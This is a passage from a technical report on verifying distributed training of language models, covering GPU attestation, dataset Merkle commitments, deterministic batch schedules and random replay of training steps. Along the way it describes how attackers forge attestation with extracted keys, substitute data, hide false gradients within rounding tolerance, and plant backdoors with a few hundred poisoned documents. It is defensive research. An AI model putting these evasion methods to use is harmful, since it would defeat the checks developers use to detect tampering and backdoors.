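3. The GPU combines its secret with the firmware measurements to derive a second key, and signs a report with it. The report contains 64 records, each with the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration.
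4. A verifier checks the signature and the certificates, asks an NVIDIA service whether any certificate is no longer valid, and downloads the reference values for that firmware and driver version. One mismatch is enough for the GPU to fail.
5. If everything matches, the user can let the GPU start work, and its owner can release keys to it.

In a training cluster, the developer could act on the attestation result by withholding the keys that decrypt the dataset and the credentials for joining the all-reduce until a machine passes the check. A machine that failed could not contribute a gradient.

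The GPU's report covers its firmware and configuration, but not the training program. That program runs on the server's main processor, where it loads the examples and launches computations on the GPU, so the processor needs its own report.

### Joining the processor and the GPUs

The processor signs a report containing a measurement of the software that the confidential virtual machine loaded at launch. On a server with Intel processors and NVIDIA B200 GPUs, the remote party checks both this report and the GPU's own, and the GPU releases the keys for its protected session only after attestation succeeds (Asad and Grunseid, 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*).

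The processor and the GPU also need a protected connection, because the host computer can reach the wires and buffers between them. According to Gu and colleagues, the driver inside the virtual machine and the GPU agree on a shared secret at startup and derive all their session keys from it. The driver and the GPU use these keys to encrypt the data they exchange and detect changes to it.

The GPU's protection therefore depends on the processor's. The virtual machine configures the GPU and holds all the code and data before sending them to it, so an attacker who takes over the virtual machine has effectively taken over the GPU's work too. A genuine GPU report proves little if the processor report is false, and it may even come from a GPU in another computer. In a June conference talk, NVIDIA engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed binding separate components into one trusted system as one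 of the problems still to solve.

How much the processor's report covers also depends on the cloud provider. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, compares several. On Microsoft Azure, the processor measures a layer of Microsoft's software, which manages the measurements of the customer's system. On Google Cloud, customers can confirm they are running the firmware Google intended but can't inspect its source code. A developer would have to make sure the measurements extend to the training program and its settings.

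### What exists in 2026

NVIDIA released its first version in 2023, and at first a confidential virtual machine could use only one GPU. Larger protected units followed:

| System | Protected unit | Traffic between GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 servers | 8 GPUs and 4 switches | Not encrypted |
| B200 servers | 8 GPUs | Encrypted |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 72 GPUs and 36 processors | Encrypted, according to NVIDIA |

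NVIDIA left out encryption between GPUs on the H100 and H200 servers to improve performance, but the attestation covers both the GPUs and the switches that connect them. According to NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms*, all the GPUs on a host must belong to the same virtual machine, at least with NVIDIA's confidential containers. The developer therefore accepts or rejects a whole server at a time.

The Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the protected unit to a full rack. NVIDIA (2026) announced in May that production was increasing and shipments would begin in the autumn. It named Microsoft Azure and CoreWeave among the cloud providers adopting its confidential computing. NVIDIA describes the rack as a single security domain that protects models and training data at close to normal speed, but no independent test of the rack's security or training speed appears to have come out yet.

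A rack is still small compared with a large training run. The 16,384 GPUs that trained Llama 3 405B would fill 228 racks of 72, or 2,048 eight-GPU servers. Nertney and Gilson's talk covered an NVIDIA solution for confidential computing across several machines, as well as inconsistent implementations and gaps in the standards for attestation policy. NVIDIA now also offers Confidential Bare Metal, a version of confidential computing for AI companies that run dedicated machines without virtualisation.

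Exchanging gradients between protected servers is also indirect. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that this is impossible in confidential mode on the B200. Data must instead pass from the GPU to its server's processor, across to the other server's processor, and on to the other GPU. A new standard for attaching devices securely should remove the detour, but the hardware and drivers they used did not yet support it.

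### What protection costs in training

Encryption slows training mainly through communication. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted the operations it adds. A ring all-reduce among n GPUs takes n − 1 steps to add up the pieces of the gradient and another n − 1 to distribute the totals. At each step, a GPU encrypts one message and decrypts another, and both operations include a cryptographic check against tampering. With k all-reduces per training step, each GPU therefore performs:

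4k(n − 1) operations

Software normally splits the gradient into many small all-reduces so that communication can overlap with computation. For GPT-2-XL, an older language model, k is 142, which gives 1,704 operations per step on four GPUs and 3,976 on eight. Sending the gradient in fewer, larger pieces reduces k, and this made a great difference in the tests:

| Test | Hardware | Time compared with unprotected training |
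|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, average of all models | 4 GPUs, emulated | 8.68 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL | 4 GPUs, emulated | 41.6 times |
| Lee and colleagues, GPT-2-XL, larger pieces | 4 GPUs, emulated | 3.03 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, 41 billion weights | 8 B200 GPUs | 1.13 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, same model, 8-bit arithmetic | 8 B200 GPUs | 1.24 times |
| Asad and Grunseid, mixture-of-experts model | 8 B200 GPUs | 1.11 times |

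The very large slowdowns come from an emulation. NVIDIA had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption code to run on the GPUs. For language models, the emulation's running times differed from those of a real protected H100 by 1.3% on average. But that comparison used a single GPU, so it could not test the traffic between GPUs, which caused most of the slowdown. GPT-2-XL also processed only one example per GPU at each step, so it did little computation relative to the amount of communication.

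Asad and Grunseid measured the slowdown on real hardware by switching protection on and off on the same server. Their employer, Confidential.ai, sells confidential computing, but their results are far more relevant to current machines than the emulation. They attribute the entire slowdown to encrypted communication between GPUs. NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of normal speed is for inference, the use of a finished model, and does not apply to training.

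Even these newer tests leave out the operation that matters most here, the averaging of gradients between workers. The two runs with 41 billion weights divided a single copy of the model among all eight GPUs, so the whole server was one worker. Asad and Grunseid also did not measure traffic between servers, which Lee and colleagues expect to be limited by the speed of encryption on the main processors.

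The B200 server moved encrypted data between a GPU and the processor at about 10 gigabytes per second. In a ring all-reduce for a model with a billion weights, each worker sends about 8 gigabytes. If each worker were a single GPU, this would take at least 0.8 seconds per step at that speed. Training software could do some of this transfer during computation, but a large run might still slow down considerably.

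### From an attested worker to a trusted gradient

NVIDIA describes attestation as confirmation that systems are "authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". Whether a developer can trust an attested worker's gradient depends on five premises, and attestation supports some of them much better than others:

| Premise | Support from attestation | What would break it |
|---|---|---|
| The hardware is genuine | Strong, while the chip's keys stay secret | A forged report |
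| The machine loaded the approved code | Strong, if the measurement includes the training program | Gradient tampering through changed software |
| The code stayed unmodified while running | Indirect, through isolation | Gradient tampering after a break-in during the run |
| The code is correct | None | A bug, or a harmful change made before approval |
| The inputs are the intended ones | None by default | Substitution at the worker or upstream poisoning |

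Suppose again that worker 4's honest gradient is −3 and the attacker wants the worker to send +1. If the attacker edits the training program before launch, the program's hash changes, so the attestation report no longer matches the reference values and the developer withholds the keys. Unlike robust aggregation, this check does not depend on the gradient's value, so it works equally well against a false gradient that resembles the honest ones.

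The attacker could instead leave the program alone and change the gradient on its way to the other workers. Attestation alone does not protect network traffic, but attested workers can encrypt and authenticate their messages, as in the tests by Lee and colleagues. A gradient changed in transit would then fail authentication.

The launch measurement does not cover changes made after launch. An intruder who exploits a bug in the software inside the virtual machine can change the running program while the original report remains valid. Isolation does not protect against this, because the intruder is already inside the virtual machine.

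Isolation from the host also has gaps. Gu and colleagues found that NVIDIA protects the contents of most commands and bulk data, but leaves some control information in memory that the host can access. A hostile host might be able to make the GPU reorder, repeat or skip commands. They call this a partial loss of integrity and reported it to NVIDIA, but did not show that anyone could use it to choose a gradient. They also could not check how CUDA, NVIDIA's main computing software, protects training data and GPU programs, because its code is closed.

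Attestation doesn't show that the training code is correct, because a hash only identifies a program. If an employee slipped a harmful change into the code before the developer approved it, every attested worker would run that code and every report would match the approved hash. Developers can review their own code, but they have to rely on NVIDIA for the GPU's closed firmware.

In *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) distinguish data integrity from computational integrity, which means that an output came from running a given program on a given input. They add that a trusted computer can show which source its data came from, but not that the data are correct.

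If worker 4 runs the approved program on a substituted example and so arrives at +1, its attestation report is the same as an honest worker's, because the hardware is genuine and the code is unmodified. The report is also the same if the official dataset already contained the wrong answer. A system needs an additional mechanism to attest which data a worker used, as VerifiableFL does.

Attestation is much better at stopping gradient tampering than data poisoning. This helps a developer who fears a ruined model, since false gradients ruin a model more effectively than poisoned data does. It helps less against a backdoor, because an attacker who can't change the software but still controls its training data may need only a few hundred poisoned documents to plant one.

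### Recording the computation as it runs

Recording what happens after launch is one way to learn more about it. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents Sentinel, a system for small devices in federated learning. This Sentinel is unrelated to the similarly named paper on decentralised training.

Sentinel adds monitoring code to the training program. A recorder in the device's trusted execution environment logs which functions the program calls, in what order, and how it uses important variables such as the weights, gradients and loss. After each round, the device signs this record together with its model update and a fresh number from the server, so that it can't reuse an old record. The server accepts the update only if the record shows that the program followed the expected path and, for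 example, computed the gradients by backpropagation.

Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 clients training image classifiers and tested attacks that redirected the program to a malicious optimiser or replaced the honest update. No backdoor worked in any of the eight settings with Sentinel. Backdoors succeeded in 8% to 71% of triggered tests with plain averaging, and in nearly all with Krum. On Raspberry Pi computers, recording made training 8.7% to 20% slower and used less than 1% more memory. The server checked each report in under 7 milliseconds.

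Both kinds of attack change exactly what Sentinel records, which helps explain its perfect score. The experiments do not show that it would catch an attack that leaves the recorded behaviour intact. Zhang and colleagues also describe Sentinel as a defence against data poisoning. It makes each client's private dataset read-only before training starts, which prevents later changes but can't reveal poison that was already there. Sentinel also does not directly protect against physical attacks.

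It is unclear whether the approach would work in a data centre. The largest tests used small image and text classifiers on ordinary processors, whereas a language model's gradient comes from thousands of operations running in parallel on GPUs. Asad and Grunseid note that NVIDIA disables detailed tracing of GPU programs in confidential mode so that the traces don't leak protected data. A similar recorder for GPUs would probably need NVIDIA's support.

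### When the attacker holds the machine

An attestation report can be trusted only if the keys that sign it stay secret. In September and October 2025, researchers disclosed two attacks, WireTap and TEE.fail, that extracted such keys from servers they could physically access. WireTap worked on an older generation of memory, but TEE.fail also works on the newer generation, so it affects the Intel and AMD virtual machines that NVIDIA's GPU protection depends on.

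Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) report in their conference poster *TEE.fail* that the equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with an earlier estimate of about $170,000 for this kind of attack. With a key from a fully updated Intel machine, they could sign false reports that passed verification. They also ran GPU programs without protection while passing NVIDIA's attestation, and presented another computer's GPU report as their own. Schneier (2025) points out in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that the attacker must also control the core of the operating system. This is hardly an obstacle for whoever operates the machine.

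According to SecurityWeek, Intel and AMD responded that their products' protections don't cover physical attacks. The Ritual engineer's post says that Intel can't fix the memory encryption in existing processors with an update, and that AMD plans no firmware fix. Affected machines will therefore stay vulnerable as long as they are in use. NVIDIA says that attestation ensures a Vera Rubin system is "tamper-proof". Chuang and colleagues tested only Intel and AMD processors, so their results neither support nor refute that claim for NVIDIA's own Vera processor.

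The risk from these physical attacks depends on who houses the worker. In a company's own data centre, a network intruder cannot carry them out, and an outsider would have to get past guards and locked doors. A technician with access to the servers is a more realistic threat. A developer who rents machines has to trust the cloud provider's physical security as well as the chip.

In open training over the internet, a possible attacker has physical access to the machine, so a valid report is weak evidence even that the approved code is running. Many participants also could not produce a valid report, because most of the machines in *Agora*'s public run had consumer GPUs, and NVIDIA's list of GPUs for confidential containers includes only server models.

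Operators can respond by checking where a processor is as well as what it runs. Chuang and colleagues suggest verifying that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in one. Intel has published a format called Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which an operator signs a statement that it controls a particular processor. Its tools had not been released when the Ritual engineer wrote about it. The signature would be most useful for rented machines, because a company training in its own data centre would only be vouching for itself.

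## Tying the run to a fixed dataset

Attestation doesn't show which text a worker processed, so a developer who wants to stop a worker from substituting other text also has to control what the program reads. The first step is a data commitment, which is a fingerprint of the dataset.

### Fingerprinting eight documents

The fingerprint comes from a hash function. SHA-256, a common choice, turns a file of any size into 32 bytes, and nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same hash.

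A developer could hash the whole dataset as a single file, but checking one document would then mean reading everything. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing in pairs. Suppose the dataset consists of eight documents, D1 to D8, and H is the hash function:

| Level | Hashes |
|---|---|
| Single documents | h1 = H(D1), h2 = H(D2), and so on to h8 |
| Pairs | h12 = H(h1, h2), and likewise h34, h56 and h78 |
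| Groups of four | h1234 = H(h12, h34) and h5678 = H(h56, h78) |
| Root | H(h1234, h5678) |

The root is the commitment. If someone changes a word in D5, then h5, h56, h5678 and the root all change, so the new root doesn't match the one on record. The other eleven hashes stay the same.

To check D5, a machine needs the document, the recorded root and three other hashes: h6, h78 and h1234. It computes h5 from the document, then combines it with h6 to get h56, with h78 to get h5678, and with h1234 to get the root. It never reads the other seven documents. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains that checking one of n documents takes log₂ n extra hashes. For one document in a billion, that is 30 hashes, or less than a kilobyte.

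The root exposes changes only to data that the bottom-level hashes cover. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which concerns a dataset of sound recordings, hashes each recording together with its label, so changing a single label changes the root. The training program compares the root with the recorded value before it loads anything and stops if they differ. The developer can also publish the root in an append-only log, which keeps an intruder from quietly replacing it later.

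### From a fixed dataset to a fixed batch

A match with the root shows that a document belongs to the dataset, but not that worker 4 should be processing it at this step or that the worker trained on it at all. To stop substitution, the run therefore needs a committed dataset, a fixed order of batches and a data loader that enforces both.

*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) fixes the order by computing each batch from the step number and a seed (the starting number for a random-number generator), so anyone with the seed can work out which examples belong in the batch. *OVIG* (2026), a protocol for checking a training provider's work, fixes the dataset, the initial model and the training rules before the run begins, so that the provider and its checkers can reconstruct the same schedule.

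A loader that combined the pieces would work as follows:

1. It computes from the seed and the step number which examples this worker should process.
2. It fetches them from storage, along with the hashes needed to check them.
3. It recomputes the root for each example and compares it with the recorded one.
4. It passes the examples to the training program if they match, and otherwise stops and reports the mismatch.

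In the earlier four-worker case, worker 4 should process an example with x = 1 and y = 4. If an attacker who controls the storage supplies y = 0 instead, the loader computes a root that doesn't match the expected one and rejects the example, so the worker never calculates the false gradient of +1.

The loader must be part of the attested software, and the measurement must include the root and the seed. Otherwise an intruder could remove the check. As with any attested program, an intruder could still break into the loader during the run.

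*PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest published system. It runs on a server with an Intel processor and one NVIDIA H100, and records what the training program reads instead of rejecting bad examples immediately. A verifier later compares the record with the expected value.

If a dataset fits in the server's protected memory, the system hashes it once while loading it. Language-model datasets are usually too large for this and stay on an ordinary disk, where an attacker could alter them after an initial check. The system therefore hashes every record at the moment the program reads it. Because training software reads records in random order, Chantasantitam and colleagues use a hash that does not depend on the order:

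MSH(M) = Π h(b)^(M_b)

Here M is the collection of records read, h(b) turns record b into a number, and M_b counts how often the program read it. The system multiplies these numbers in a finite number system. To catch a disk that returns the wrong record, it hashes each record together with the position the program asked for. If the program asks for record 5 and receives record 7, the product comes out wrong. The product is the same whatever order the program requests the records in, so a verifier has to rely on the attested code for the order.

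### How training software fixes the order

The schedule needs little new technology, because training software already shuffles data with a pseudorandom number generator, which produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. PyTorch's standard sampler for distributed training adds the number of the current pass through the data to a fixed seed. Each worker shuffles the full list of examples with the resulting seed, so they all get the same order without exchanging messages.

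Each worker then takes its turn down the list, as if someone were dealing cards. Suppose the shuffle of the eight documents gives 3, 7, 1, 6, 8, 2, 5, 4. With four workers, the assignments are:

| Worker | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D3 | D8 |
| 2 | D7 | D2 |
| 3 | D1 | D5 |
| 4 | D6 | D4 |

The developer can reproduce this table at any time on an ordinary computer. Unlike gradients, document numbers have no rounding errors, so the result should match exactly.

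The developer can reproduce the workers' data assignments only if they know both the seed and the settings in force at each step. If one of four workers drops out and the software divides the same list among three, nearly all the assignments change. After a restart, the loader must continue from the right place in the list. Large runs restart often, so the developer also needs a reliable log of restarts and worker counts.

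Before training a small model, Chantasantitam and colleagues split their text into tokens and joined the tokens into sequences of 1,024. A commitment to the original documents can't directly verify these sequences, so the developer can either commit to them instead or attest the preparation step. Their system supports attesting the step by signing the hashes of the dataset before and after the preparation program runs.

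### Known data and private data

This assumes that someone other than the worker knows which data the worker should read. In a data centre, the owner knows this. The owner can compute the root from its own copy of the dataset, choose the seed, and give both to every worker.

In federated learning, the client computes the root from data that nobody else may see. A hospital could invent patient records and commit to them, and every later check would succeed. The commitment proves only that the data has not changed since the hospital committed to it. This still prevents a client from changing its poisoned data during training, but not from choosing poisoned data at the start.

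In open training over the internet, a participant who controls an unattested loader can switch off its checks, even if the organisers have published a root and a schedule. The organisers of the Covenant-72B run could have published both, since they assigned the text themselves.

### What three systems record

*VerifiableFL* (Guo, Paverd and colleagues, 2024) describes a federated learning system that produces a signed record for every task in every round, to cover what launch attestation leaves out. Each record contains hashes of the task's inputs, code and outputs. For the local training task, the inputs are the shared model and the client's dataset, and the output is an updated model.

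An auditor joins these records into a graph. If a client trains honestly but someone changes its update on the way to the server, the output hash in one record doesn't match the input hash in the next, so the graph is missing a link. A skipped task also changes the graph's shape. The dataset is stored on a disk with a Merkle tree, and the system checks each block as the training task reads it. The record includes the tree's root combined with a random number, which helps keep the data private.

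Guo and colleagues designed the system so that its guarantees hold even if an attacker reads everything in the protected memory, as long as the hardware's signing key stays secret. This design requires small changes to AMD's firmware that they could not make, so they tested a version with slightly weaker security on existing machines.

*Protecting Confidentiality, Privacy and Integrity in Collaborative Learning* (Chen, Dethise and colleagues, 2024) presents Citadel++, a system meant mainly to keep data and models secret. Each data owner uploads an encrypted dataset and gives the key to a key service that runs in a trusted execution environment. The service releases the key only to attested components that have the training configuration all parties agreed on, and then discards its copy. At each step, trusted code passes only that step's examples to the training code, which runs in a sandbox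 without open network access. This ties a session to particular datasets, but Chen and colleagues leave the question of whether those datasets are trustworthy to a separate check.

*Atlas* covers a model's history from data preparation to release. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (2025) hash every dataset and model that enters or leaves a stage. A trusted execution environment signs a record of what the stage did, and each record includes the hashes of the records before it. The records go into an append-only log, so a user can trace a model back to its data. The user has to trust whoever runs the log to store the correct reference values.

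The published tests are small, and they measure different things:

| Source | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | Training GPT-2 with four clients, one H100 each | Less than 10% lower training speed |
| Guo and colleagues | Reading from the protected disk | 62% lower reading speed |
| Chen and colleagues | Sandbox, fine-tuning a 12-layer language model, 64 examples per batch | 3.6% |
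| Chen and colleagues | Sandbox, tiny image classifier, 64 examples per batch | 44.3% |
| Spoczynski and colleagues | Fine-tuning small language models, preliminary results | Less than 8% |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | Computing statistics on a book collection, hashing each record as it is read | 577 minutes instead of 332 |

The large figures come from jobs that do little computation per byte of data, whereas training a language model does a lot. If the disk in the VerifiableFL test reached its rated 200 megabytes per second without protection, it would deliver about 76 with protection. The 65,536 tokens that one GPU processed per step in an earlier example take up about 128 kilobytes, so the protected disk could supply data for nearly 600 such steps per second. Chantasantitam and colleagues put their system's overhead below 11% for common operations, which include more computation-heavy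 work.

None of these systems protects against the physical attacks on signing keys, which would let an attacker sign a record of data that the worker never read.

### Coordination across many machines

*Atlas* (Spoczynski et al., 2025) lists distributed training as future work. Supporting it would require several trusted execution environments to attest to one another and verify the data passing between them. The follow-up, *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025), instead moves the hashing of large models from the main processor to the GPU. Its hardware attestation still depends on a forthcoming Intel feature for connecting processors and GPUs securely. No published version of *Atlas* appears to coordinate training machines yet.

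VerifiableFL does link records from different participants, but its clients exchange models once per round, whereas data-centre workers exchange gradients at every step. Guo and colleagues needed 0.69 seconds to hash one gigabyte on an ordinary processor. At that rate, hashing the 4-gigabyte gradient of a model with a billion weights would take almost three seconds per step. Hashing on the GPU could be considerably faster.

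Stopping substitution requires less. Each worker's loader can check its own examples against the shared root, and hashing 128 kilobytes at the same speed takes about a tenth of a millisecond. The machines would only have to agree on the root, the seed and the number of workers. This looks feasible with existing parts, although none of the systems described here has been shown to do it in a large pretraining run. Other researchers are trying to avoid complete records. *Training Witnesses* (2026), for example, proposes sampled checks that can also show that a trainer did not use certain data.

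### Poison that is already in the dataset

None of these methods detects upstream poisoning, because the developer hashes a poisoned example like any other. During training, the loader finds that the example matches the root and passes it on.

Guo and colleagues state that they did not design their system to detect poison that was present before training. A data provider can prove that it ran an agreed filter on the dataset, but this does not prove how well the filter recognises poison.

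A commitment still helps after someone finds a suspicious document. The developer can prove that the document was in the dataset and use the schedule to look up when each worker processed it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* also includes each example's source and licence in its hash, which would help the developer find other documents from the same supplier.

The developer can narrow the gap by committing to the data earlier. If the developer hashes each page on arrival and attests every later stage, an intruder can't insert documents between collection and training without causing a mismatch. The collected data could still have been unsound to begin with.

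### Proving how the data were collected

Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, try to extend the proof back to the moment a device takes a measurement. They work with small devices, such as smart electricity meters, that train a shared model on their own readings. Their method, Proofs of Stateful Execution, shows that a device ran a particular function on the right input and on data nobody had altered since the previous run.

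The device has a small protected area, separate from its ordinary software. When the server requests a reading, code in the protected area checks the request, hashes the device's program and blocks interruptions while the program takes the reading. The protected code then stores a hash of the updated dataset. Before the next reading or training run, it checks the dataset against that hash and does not sign a proof if they differ. The server first has the device prove that its dataset is empty, so every later entry must come from a proven reading.

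In a test on a simple circuit board, the method detected both an altered dataset and an altered model update. Local training took 23 seconds, and the method added about 0.6 seconds. Unlike an ordinary commitment, the method also prevents a client from committing to invented readings, because each reading needs a proof from the sensor program.

The proof shows that the device recorded a measurement correctly, but it does not rule out tampering with what was measured. Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes exclude attackers who manipulate the hardware or the physical surroundings. If someone holds a flame to a thermometer, for example, the device will correctly prove that it recorded a high temperature.

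For web text, the equivalent of the sensor would be an attested version of the crawler, the program that downloads pages. It could check the website's security certificate and sign each page's address, the time and a hash of the content. This would stop an intruder from inventing pages or altering them after download. It would be possible in principle, but no published system appears to do it for a pretraining dataset.

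It would do little against the attackers that Souly and colleagues describe, who edit public pages before a developer collects them. The crawler would accurately record that the page contained the poisoned text, just as it would record a poisoned comment under a genuine news article. Attackers on the web ordinarily change the surroundings that the "sensor" measures, which requires no special access.

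Authors or publishers could sign their text, which would move the check earlier still. *Atlas* already stores its records in C2PA, a format that photographers and news organisations use to document an image's origin and edits. A developer could accept only text signed by publishers it trusts. That would exclude anonymous comments, but also most of the web. A signature shows who published a text, not whether it contains a trigger. A developer who wants to train on the open web still has to examine the text itself.

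## Recomputing and proving training steps

A developer can use a hashed dataset and a fixed schedule to work out which examples a worker should have processed, but not whether the gradient it reported came from them. The developer can check that by recalculating the gradient on another machine, which is known as replay. Large training runs already repeat some steps, though for a different reason.

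### Checks for faulty chips

Chips sometimes miscalculate without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) attributes most cases in large runs to hidden defects that cause errors only under certain conditions or after long use. *TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Google's Gemini team that such faults could affect Gemini training every one to two weeks.

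Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the checks in a later run, which used several groups of 8,960 chips in more than one data centre. When a step's metrics look suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step and compares checksums of each chip's intermediate results. Engineers can find a failing chip this way within minutes, which could take hours on earlier runs. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats (about one in 6,700 of all steps) revealed hardware corruption.

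*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes recomputing the latest step when the size of the gradient or weight updates changes suddenly. This limited the damage from faults in models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. *TrainSDC* always computes one sensitive part of the model twice and compares short fingerprints of the results. For other parts, it compares each worker's internal signals with the median of the other workers' signals. These checks, together with a measure that makes gradients less sensitive to faults, added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time of two small language models.

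Computing something twice exposes a temporary fault because the fault is unlikely to corrupt both results in the same way. But an attacker who controls the worker's software controls both calculations, so their agreement proves little. Recomputing also misses substituted training examples, because a worker that calculates correctly on them gets the same answer every time.

Monitoring has a different limitation. It reacts only to steps that look unusual, and even real faults often look normal. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* found that the error faulty chips added to the gradient within a step was small compared with the gradient itself. *TrainSDC* found that the faults with the most lasting effect disturbed the loss only modestly at first. The gradients from a few poisoned documents may look even more ordinary, because they come from real text.

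The existing checks would probably catch a crude false gradient, such as one large enough to ruin the model in a single step. Google's run shows that a very large system can repeat a step reliably enough to compare results, which is also necessary for catching an attacker by replaying steps.

### Replaying random steps

To guard against an attacker, the developer has to choose steps at random instead of waiting for suspicious metrics, and someone other than the worker has to do the recalculation. One check would work as follows:

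1. The worker sends its gradient and records a hash of it, without knowing whether anyone will check this step.
2. The developer selects the step at random.
3. A trusted machine loads the weights from the start of the step, the examples and any random settings, and computes the gradient.
4. The developer compares the result with what the worker reported.

Suppose k of the worker's steps are false and the developer checks each step with probability p. A single false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k escape with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

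1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 250, this is about 92%. Other values give:

| False steps | 0.1% of steps checked | 1% checked | 5% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 63.4% | 99.4% |
| 250 | 22.1% | 91.9% | More than 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The row for 250 corresponds to the gibberish backdoor of Souly and colleagues if each poisoned document falls in a different step. If several fall in the same step, there are fewer false steps to find. If the developer checks 1% of steps, the first detection comes on average at the hundredth false step. The developer then knows that the worker is compromised but not when the false steps began, and has to replay the worker's earlier steps to find a clean checkpoint.

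Random checks are weakest against a single false gradient, which has a 99% chance of escaping them when the developer checks 1% of steps. But a false gradient has to be very large to do much harm in one step, so monitoring would probably detect it, and a cap on each worker's gradient would limit its effect.

The formula assumes the checks are independent. If the developer instead replays a single continuous 1% of the run, and the false steps are close together, the replay will probably catch either many of them or none. The chance of detection could then be close to 1%, however many false steps there are.

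The replay also has to cover the affected worker's part of the batch. If the developer selects 1% of steps but recomputes only one of 1,000 workers in each, the chance of checking any particular worker's step is 0.001%. The developer would then catch a worker that falsified 250 steps only about 0.25% of the time. Recomputing every worker's part in 1% of steps brings the chance of detection back to 92%, for about 1% more computation.

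Replaying a step also requires storing the weights as they were before it. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, calculate that one copy of a 405-billion-parameter model's weights takes up about 810 gigabytes, so keeping the last 100 steps would take 81 terabytes. They consider this modest for a cluster training a model of that size. To check an older step, the developer would have to start from the last checkpoint saved before it and repeat the steps in between.

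The recorded hash must also match the gradient that entered the all-reduce, or a worker could record one gradient and send another. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a separate device on the network that hashes the traffic between machines. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a system that also relies on network taps, and on recomputing randomly chosen records in an isolated facility. Both proposals are for outsiders who distrust the developer, but a developer could use such a device to check a single worker.

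### Which examples the replay uses

Whether replay can expose substitution depends on where the trusted machine gets its examples. Take worker 4, whose honest gradient is −3 but which reports +1:

| How the +1 arose | Replay on the worker's own copy of the data | Replay on the independently assigned batch |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient tampering | −3, exposed | −3, exposed |
| Substitution at the worker | +1, not exposed | −3, exposed |
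| Upstream poisoning | +1, not exposed | +1, not exposed |

If the trusted machine gets the examples from worker 4, and worker 4 has substituted its data, it can hand over the substitutes and its calculation will pass the check. The developer must instead look up the assignment in the committed schedule and fetch the examples from a source that the worker can't alter. A check for faulty chips doesn't need this precaution, because a broken chip doesn't change the text it reads.

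### When honest results differ

Two honest machines may not get exactly the same gradient. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. On a calculator that keeps three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. A GPU adds many numbers in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs.

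One solution is to force a fixed order, so that an honest replay matches to the last bit and the developer only has to compare hashes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that this slows training of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight H100 GPUs by 1.6% to 8.2%. Fixing the order is harder when several GPUs share a single layer. The available settings for doing so reduce communication speed by 64% to 89% for large messages between the GPUs.

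The other solution is to accept small differences, but choosing how much to allow is difficult. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) notes that raising the threshold for rounding errors reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Its method avoids the problem by using whole numbers, which have no rounding errors, but developers usually train language models with floating-point numbers.

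If each step is replayed with probability p, and a replay detects a false step with probability q, the chance of catching at least one of k false steps is 1 − (1 − pq)^k. With 1% of steps checked and 250 false steps, lowering q from 1 to one half reduces that chance from 92% to 71%.

Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards TEE-Certified DP* that a dishonest machine can hide small changes within any margin the checker allows for honest differences. In their system, a protected CPU recomputes a random selection of the gradients from unprotected GPUs. The system keeps a running total of the differences it has tolerated, so that many small ones can't add up unnoticed. On language-model tasks, this took 4.4% to 14.9% longer than ordinary training of the same kind, whereas training entirely on the protected CPU took eight to nine times as long.

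Ge and colleagues designed the system to prove that a company had added the random noise it promised for privacy. In their tests, an attacker gained little from fewer than 50 false steps. But that attacker wanted a more accurate model with less noise, so the result doesn't show how many false steps a backdoor needs.

The developer's check is much more sensitive if it compares each worker's own gradient rather than the averages or the resulting weights, and it also identifies the worker responsible. In the four-worker example, worker 4's false gradient differs from the correct one by 4, but the average differs by only 1. With 1,000 workers, the average would differ by 0.004, which could easily fall within the tolerance for rounding.

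A faulty chip can also cause a mismatch, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone attacked the run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list telling faults from attacks as an unsolved problem. A developer can remove the machine in either case, but the distinction matters when deciding whether to look for an intruder elsewhere in the cluster.

### From checkpoints to a record of every step

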